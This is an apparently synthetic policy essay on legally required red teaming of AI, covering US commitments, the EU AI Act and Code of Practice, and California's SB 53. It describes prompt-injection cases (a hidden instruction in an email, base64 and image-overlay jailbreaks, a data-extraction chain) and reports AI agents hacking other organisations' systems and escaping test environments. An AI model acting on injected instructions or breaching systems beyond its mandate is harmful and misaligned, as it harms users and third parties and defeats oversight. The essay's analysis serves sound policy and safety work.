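# Mandatory red teaming of AI systems: what regulation and standards may require, and how test results count as evidence

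## What red teaming is and how a legal duty to test is built

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix the flaws. Large developers have done it voluntarily for several years, and since 2023 governments have been working out whether to require it and on what terms. Some laws require the tests, while others require a company to disclose what it tested or to let an outsider check.

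*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation reused the colours for the United States and the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

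Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in 2024 why red teaming appeals to regulators. Regulators can set a numerical pass mark for older systems that predict or classify, but a pass mark is hard to write for a generative system because its open-ended output shifts with small changes in the wording of a request. Regulators can instead list the outcomes they want to prevent and require testers to try to cause them.

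### One email assistant, examined four ways

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's own red team, describes an AI assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction. The assistant fails to distinguish this instruction from its developer's and shows the user a malicious link. Suppose the company selling this assistant wants to know, before release, how vulnerable it is.

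It could start with a benchmark, such as a fixed set of 2,000 emails, some of which carry hidden instructions of familiar kinds. Staff run the assistant on all of them, count the failures and compare the failure rate with that of last month's version or a rival product. A benchmark is one kind of model evaluation, the broad term for any systematic test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that a benchmark measures harms people have already defined, whereas a red team also looks for harms that have no dataset yet. For example, they connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone scam from end to end.

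The company could also hire penetration testers, security specialists who try to break into the service through the mail server, the login page or the database. They may do excellent work and still miss the scammer's trick, because he sends an email instead of breaking in.

A red team starts with an attacker, such as a scammer, and works out what he wants, what he can reach and what he would try next if his first attempt failed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red teaming in roughly this way, with red teamers modelling an adversary and mapping weaknesses from that adversary's side. In practice, red teaming can overlap with penetration testing. One Microsoft operation used prompts in a little-spoken language to discover a product's internal functions, used a hidden instruction to generate a script that called them, and then ran the script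 to extract private user data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) treats the relation between red teaming, penetration testing and evaluation as still unsettled, which seems right.

An auditor starts from a claim, such as a company's statement that it tested its assistant against hidden instructions before release and fixed every serious vulnerability. The auditor compares that statement with the test logs, dates and repair records, interviews staff, and may repeat some of the attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, and may involve both. Its purpose is to provide assurance, which is justified confidence,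 based on evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most capable AI, and judge the upper two not yet feasible.

The distinction between red teaming and auditing matters when the law requires testing. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one share less about the weaknesses they know of. A red team succeeds by finding many weaknesses, while a company being audited would prefer that none were found. If a legislature accepts red-team reports as proof of compliance, it gives companies a reason to want less aggressive red teams.

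A legislature cannot rely on the term "red teaming" alone, because definitions differ. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as a third-party evaluation and as a subset of the testing that software engineers have done for four decades. By that definition, Microsoft's in-house team does not do red teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the DEF CON exercise and the publicity around GPT-4 had led people to equate red teaming with typing clever prompts, which leaves out much of its older security meaning. Majumdar and colleagues want a broader approach, in which red teams question a product at seven stages from first idea to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI.

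### What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

The term "red teaming" covers two different tests, and their results need to be interpreted differently. One measures capability, such as whether the model behind the email assistant can write working malicious code. The other measures safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that prevent or limit harm. It might check whether the assistant will write that code for a user who claims to teach a security course.

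Measuring what a model can do requires removing its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. For this reason, developers sometimes give expert testers a version without the usual guardrails, as Feffer and colleagues found. How much a weakness in the safeguards matters depends on what the model can do without them. For example, a model that knows nothing useful about malware does little damage even if its safeguards are easy to bypass.

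A model's capabilities and its safeguards also interact. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A small model often cannot read it, so an attacker gains nothing by encoding a malicious request. A larger model can read it and may comply. When they tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak, or talk out of its safety training. Greater capability can therefore increase both the harm a model could do and the number of ways to attack it. Safeguard test results also depend heavily on how testers deliver a request. One image-reading model usually refused to produce illegal content when testers typed the request but often complied when they laid the same kind of instruction over a picture, so testers who tried only text would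 have reported that the model was fairly safe.

The difference matters to lawmakers because the two problems call for different remedies. A company can often patch a filter that lets harmful output through and test it again within days. A dangerous capability is harder to remove, so the sensible response may have more to do with controlling access to the model and protecting it from theft.

### The six parts of a testing duty

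A statute that said only "Providers of AI email assistants shall red team them before release" would require very little. A company could comply by having two interns type rude questions for a morning and showing no one the results. To create a meaningful duty, the drafters have to specify whom it covers, what must be tested, by what method, who does the testing, who sees the results, and what happens after a failure. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues propose for planning a red-teaming exercise covers much the same points.

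The drafters first have to decide which providers the duty covers. They could limit it to those with more than a million users, which would spare start-ups but also miss an assistant that one hospital group uses for all its correspondence. They could use computing power, revenue or type of use instead, but each of these would also leave out some providers that matter.

Our drafters must next decide what to test. The same language model can help with short stories or summarise patient records, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the second use carries far more risk. The drafters therefore require tests of the finished assistant, with its mailbox access switched on, to check whether it reveals private messages or acts on a stranger's instructions. They also require a new test after any major change to the model or its tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can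 become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

The test method is the hardest part of the duty to write. A list of techniques soon goes out of date, and a phrase such as "adequate testing" gives an inspector nothing specific to check. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of present practice as coverage, a view of the whole range of harm that a system could do. But Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful output most easily. The invented statute therefore sets a minimum of 100 hours for each of the two harms, gives testers at least the access that a real sender of email would have, and requires them to record every attempt, successful or not. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's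 goal under stated conditions.

The provider's own staff, a hired firm or a government laboratory could run the tests. The drafters chose an outside firm that has no other business with the provider. They have not yet decided who picks the firm or who pays it.

The full report goes to a regulator within 30 days, and the public gets a summary without the working attacks. Such a rule would change current practice. Feffer and colleagues studied six well-known exercises and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of what went wrong.

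Finally, the drafters must define failure and set out its consequences. A red team may find nothing because the product is good or because the team is poor. Under the invented statute, a failure is any attack that extracts a private message and that the testers can repeat. The provider must then repair the fault and have the same firm run the attack again before release. It pays a fine if it releases the assistant without doing so. It pays nothing for the discovery itself, because fining discoveries would lead providers to seek the most lenient testers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance if there is no process for tracking and fixing what the testers find.

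### Promises and an order, 2023 to 2025

The first national attempts came from the US government. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made public commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to carry out internal and external red teaming. President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 by signing *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register. The six parts make it easy to compare the commitments with the order.

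| Part | July 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | The seven companies | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| What testers test | Weapons risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, bias and discrimination | Help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication |
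| Method | Left open, as a matter for further research | Guidance from NIST, the federal standards institute, due within 270 days |
| Who tests | Company staff and independent experts | Left open |
| Who sees the result | The public, through transparency reports | The federal government |
| What follows from a failure | Nothing specified | A description of the company's countermeasures |

The promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released, so they covered none of the products the seven companies were selling at the time. The Associated Press also pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight, but none specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

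The order gave the United States an official definition of AI red teaming: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition adds that this testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The adverbs make these features typical but not mandatory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that the definition reached beyond security and did not strictly require anyone to attack anything. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming in the order but still doubted that it described a practice concrete enough to build rules around.

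The definition of "dual-use foundation model" was clearer about how capability and safeguards count. It covered broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against misuse.

The order required companies to report, but it is less clear whether it required them to test. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about securing supplies for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to use that act to demand information. Until NIST finished its guidance, a developer had to give the government the results of any red teaming it had done on the listed dangers, so a developer that had done none had nothing to report. After that, it would have to report results from testing based on the guidance. Eichen read this as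 a requirement to red team and submit the results, and the wording does seem to presuppose tests, but the reporting clause does not order developers to run them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, developers above the 10^26 threshold would notify the department of their plans for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions, including questions about red-team tests.

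Four months later, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the federal duty to share red-team results. The first sentence of the order's definition of red teaming remains in NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which takes it from a guide to secure software development. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of new models. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order's text rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing but, according to The Record, criticised the administration for revoking an earlier order that had done some of the same things.

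### Law, code, standard and commitment

A testing duty can appear in four kinds of document. A binding law creates an obligation that an agency or court can enforce. A code of practice explains in more detail how to meet a law's general requirements, and a company can usually either follow it or show compliance another way. A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, which might cover how to run and record a test. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can stop keeping.

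*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a statute can create a duty and leave later rules to specify how it works, while voluntary guidance may explain the same practice in far more detail but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. The EU combines the binding AI Act with a voluntary code of practice that helps providers of general-purpose models demonstrate that they comply.

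A voluntary text can still become hard to refuse. No general law obliges a company to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate it into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. The order then directed White House officials to take steps towards mandating those guidelines, in whole or in part. That route closed when the order was revoked. According to a law-firm overview on Mondaq, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act gives a company an affirmative defence if it complied with the NIST framework, meaning that it can answer an accusation by proving that it did. Because penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, a careful lawyer would advise every client to follow the framework. Colorado's 2024 act, in the form that Eichen described, gave similar credit for red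 teaming itself.

Harmonised standards play a similar role in European law. Once the EU officially cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, while any other company must show that it complies without the help of that presumption.

Buyers, insurers and courts can apply the same pressure without any AI statute. A government can require its suppliers to meet a standard. Insurers want comparable data on risk before they write a policy. A business that deploys an AI system today does not know what a court will later regard as reasonable care, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a recognised independent assessment lets it document that care in advance. If most firms in a trade obtain an assessment, a firm without one starts to look negligent. Brundage and colleagues also describe early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal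 oversight can later demand. The first workable procedure for red teaming may therefore become a legal requirement, even if its writers do not intend it to. In the July 2023 document, the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

People who accept that AI systems need adversarial testing still disagree about what the law should require, and their positions fall into six groups.

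- The law should oblige developers to test their most capable models and to reduce the risks they find, as the EU does for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale danger from such models.
- The law should leave testing to developers but make them publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do.
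- Independent evaluators should check developers' work, under audit laws or through private verifiers that the government licenses.
- The government should test the most capable models itself before their release.
- Technical standards and the rules of particular sectors, such as medical devices, should carry the duty in place of a general law on AI.
- Governments should impose no binding mandate, and should rely on voluntary testing and on the law that already exists.

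## The case for a legal duty on developers: the EU rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, and lets a regulator check the work. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

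### Why the duty falls on the developer

The Commission's argument starts from the fact that one model can be used in many products. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in July 2025 that the Commission was focusing on companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI because many other AI systems in the EU run on their models. In its press release, the Commission warned that some models could carry systemic risks such as "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons", or could escape their developers' control. A firm that builds hospital software on such a model can test its own product, but it usually can't retrain the model or examine it with the safeguards switched off. The developer can do both, and a repair to the model reaches every product built on it.

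Competition is a reason to make the testing compulsory. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Brussels had warned that fierce competition was pushing powerful models onto the market without sufficient safety testing (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer that tests for an extra month gives its rivals a month to get ahead. If the law requires the same testing of all developers, each loses less ground by being cautious.

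The case for a regulator with its own powers draws heavily on events in the spring of 2026, when the Commission had no such powers it could use. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had by then held "four to five meetings" with Commission officials about its Mythos model, and a spokesperson said it was too early to speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly. What European officials could learn about two comparable models therefore depended on how much each company chose to share.

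That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. A Commission official told reporters that the incidents "highlight the importance" of monitoring by developers (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). But Anthropic's break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are also evidence that testing itself can cause harm.

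### What the AI Act requires

The testing duty applies only to models with systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

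Because of the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to prove what each large model can do before the duties apply. It can also designate a smaller model as subject to the duties if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

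Under *Art. 52 AI Act*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model.

The adversarial-testing duty is in *Article 55*, reproduced on the AI Act reference site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks more generally, report serious incidents and corrective measures to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), and protect the model and its physical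 infrastructure against cyberattack.

Under this wording, a developer that has run no adversarial tests is in breach, whereas Biden's order left that question open. The wording also connects the tests to mitigation, so a provider that finds a serious weakness and only files the result hasn't met its obligations. But Article 55 doesn't set a minimum number of hours, a list of attacks or a pass mark, and it doesn't specify who should do the testing. The reference to the state of the art keeps the duty from going out of date, but a provider and the regulator can disagree about what the state of the art was when the provider tested.

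In the European Commission's text, Article 53 sets the basic documentation duties, which apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models pose systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation of each model, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Some guides place the adversarial testing duty in the wrong article. Agent Liability EU, a website about liability for AI agents, puts it in Article 53 and the documentation duties in Article 52.

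The mistake matters because the two articles cover different companies. The provider of a modest general-purpose model must document the testing it does, but Article 53 doesn't require it to red team. Article 53 also excuses many open-source developers from the technical documentation, though not those whose models pose systemic risk. Article 55 has no open-source exception. The largest models fall under both articles, so the record of attacks that a developer keeps under Article 55 is among the documents the regulator can demand.

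### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 gives little detail about method, so developers need to know what would satisfy it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice and published it on 10 July 2025. The chapter that affects testers most, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET called this chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

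Developers who sign the Code agree to write a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide account of how they assess and reduce systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to set out levels of risk, the criteria for judging a risk acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each level. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

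The full risk assessment comes before release and starts with a list of what could go wrong. The list always includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a supporter of the Code called these four non-negotiable. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories then write scenarios of how each risk could develop in the real world. A scenario gives the red team a particular attacker and goal to work from.

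Next, the developer analyses each risk. It collects information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and research literature, and evaluates the model itself. It then works out how the harm could occur, estimates the risk, and monitors the model after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists adversarial testing among the methods for this analysis. Samwald and colleagues distinguish full evaluations from lighter, often automated checks that a developer runs at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute. The lighter checks don't have to meet the Code's detailed testing standards, but a worrying result can require a deeper assessment.

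The standards for full evaluations are strict about elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A careless tester can make a capable model look harmless by giving it too little time or the wrong tools. The Code therefore asks for state-of-the-art methods that minimise both this error and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers have to match both the resources of likely attackers and how people will use the model. They might allow it more computation for each answer, connect it to software tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow task). Some developers already did part of this in 2025. In the institute's comparison of eight companies, one practice was to report whether a model succeeded at least once in five attempts, which is closer to the position of an attacker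 who can keep trying.

Signatories also agree to keep assessing how effective their safeguards are, taking into account the software around the model and the computing resources available when people use it. The software matters because a filter that stops a request in a chat window may do nothing when the same model runs inside another company's product. If a safeguard becomes materially less effective, the company may have to reassess its whole framework before the usual twelve months have passed.

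The testers need skill, time and equipment. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources separate headings in its template for a company's framework.

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators with relevant expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already proven acceptable, or if it made reasonable efforts but couldn't secure a qualified evaluator. When external evaluators take part, the developer must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

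An early draft was firmer. According to The Decoder, it would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators. Each exception in the final version is reasonable on its own, since few organisations can test for biological risk and a minor update may not need a new team. But together they let the developer judge first whether outside testers are necessary. The comparison with an earlier model depends partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This is a weakness because outside testers are most useful for finding harms that no benchmark covers.

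The developer uses the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own framework. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code doesn't set a common threshold, so two developers could reach different decisions on the same result. But each must justify its criteria to the AI Office, and unusually lenient criteria would stand out when compared with other developers'.

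The developer reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. The framework covers how the company handles risk in general, while the report covers what it did for one model. In the early draft, the equivalent document contained test results, descriptions of the scientific methods and assessments of how well each safety measure worked. A company that promised elaborate biological testing in its framework would have to account for that testing in the report, so the regulator could compare the two.

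### Who signed, and what the others must show

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless it follows a harmonised standard, and none exists yet. In practice it has to write its own testing procedure and persuade officials, who will know the Code well, that the procedure is good enough. I expect most companies to find signing cheaper. The Code also lets smaller companies use simplified methods where that is proportionate.

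Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It does help a developer facing a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office might doubt a developer's report that its safeguards stop users from getting help with serious cyberattacks.

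The office can begin informally, through a structured dialogue with the developer. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can then request the documentation that the developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials could use this power to ask for the record of every attack the red team tried, including those that failed.

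If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text of the Act. It must first consult the AI Board, which helps to coordinate the Act's enforcement. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, even if nobody has accused the developer of a breach. The Commission may hire independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

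Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission's access to a model for evaluation may include the source code, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could see which attacks the officials tried and patch the model against only those. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months.

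*Article 93* of the European Commission's text allows the Commission to ask a developer for mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the problem during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

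Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the testing duty. To get a developer to improve its red teaming, the Commission would therefore have to rely on a binding commitment, a request for mitigation after an evaluation, or the threat of a fine. The omission probably won't stop a determined regulator, but it is strange in a law that makes testing central to controlling systemic risk.

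The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The higher figures in some news reports, up to 7 per cent, apply to other breaches of the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request for information, so it needn't complete every earlier step first.

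Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because this procedure takes time, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and an initial review suggests a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

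Other companies can also start this process. On 31 July 2026 the Commission published details of its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which lets a firm whose product runs on someone else's model report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55. Such a firm may notice a failing safeguard before the AI Office does, but it may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

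### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after the powers took effect. One set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the other set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients of that set, so the number of companies facing questions about testing is unknown and could be much smaller than 30.

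In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI agents, Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss these and other losses of control. Arab 48 noted that a request for information does not mean the Commission has found a breach. Virkkunen rejected the suggestion that the Act was already out of date, pointing out that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

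The main legal dispute so far is whether the rules apply to models still in testing. Some lawyers told Punto Informatico that they don't. The Act's definition supports this view, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also describes this limit. A Commission official replied that the rules won't apply during testing, but will apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

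Both sides can find support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which favours the Commission. But the Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market, and a model that breaks out of a test hasn't obviously been offered to anyone. Signatories of the Code would find it harder to object, since they agreed to assess and mitigate risks during development, before release. That agreement is voluntary, though, and a court may decide that it can't extend the Act.

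In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk cites a report by the news outlet Rapporteur in which the Commission's spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. When Uuk described these questions on 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

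### The developer's own word

Much of this system depends on what developers declare about themselves. A developer reports that its model has crossed the compute threshold, chooses the level of risk it will accept, and runs most of the tests. It also decides whether it needs outside evaluators and writes the report that the AI Office relies on.

Supporters of the Act have also made this objection. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warned that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to keep the duty and build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results.

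Defenders can reply that the law already makes a false declaration risky. Income tax also begins with a declaration by the taxpayer, and it works reasonably well where inspectors can examine the taxpayer's records. The AI Office can demand the test records, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers or send in its own experts with the same access to the model as an employee. Developers therefore have good reason to report honestly, even if the office examines only a few models each year.

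I find this reply persuasive about lying but much less so about weak testing. A developer might give its red team a week and ordinary tools, find nothing, and report that result accurately. Officials with the full records could see that the effort was thin, but they wouldn't know what a better team would have found. They would have to retest the model to find out, using people at least as good at drawing out its capabilities as the developer's own staff. The Commission has had the legal right to do this since August 2026 but has not yet shown that it is able to.

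## The case for requiring disclosure: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The EU requires state-of-the-art testing, though experts still disagree about what makes a good test. California and New York instead require the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what they found, but let them choose the tests.

### Why publication might come before prescription

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California safety bill, and asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on how the state should govern AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), observed that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A medicines regulator can ask for a randomised trial because researchers broadly agree on what a good one involves, but there is no such agreement about any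 test of a frontier model.

If a legislature prescribes a test anyway, the choice may last. Bommasani and colleagues used the early history of the internet to argue that early decisions about design and governance limit later ones. Suppose a 2023 statute had required developers to test every model with a fixed list of typed questions about weapons. Developers would have hired staff and built tools to pass that test, which would have shown nothing about whether a model acting as an agent could break into computers on its own.

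The report therefore recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. Developers hold most of this information, and the report listed pre-release testing among the areas where the public knows too little. If all developers published their methods, outsiders could compare them, and reports of harm after release would show which tests had missed something. For example, if a developer's test found no serious cyber risk in a model that later broke into a hospital's network, other developers would have reason to distrust that test.

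In the report, Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Besides disclosure, they wanted independent checks on safety claims and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, applies the argument to the law that California has since passed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to ease the dilemma because a government can pass it before knowing which tests to require. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so it isn't a detached assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both, has since joined Anthropic. But Ziosi and colleagues don't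 claim that disclosure is enough, and they expect California to need stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

Mandatory disclosure also has support from the right and from industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic backed the California law partly because it relied on disclosure rather than prescriptive technical requirements.

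### What California requires developers to publish

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

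The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

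Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, its account of how it manages these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, and five of them bear directly on testing:

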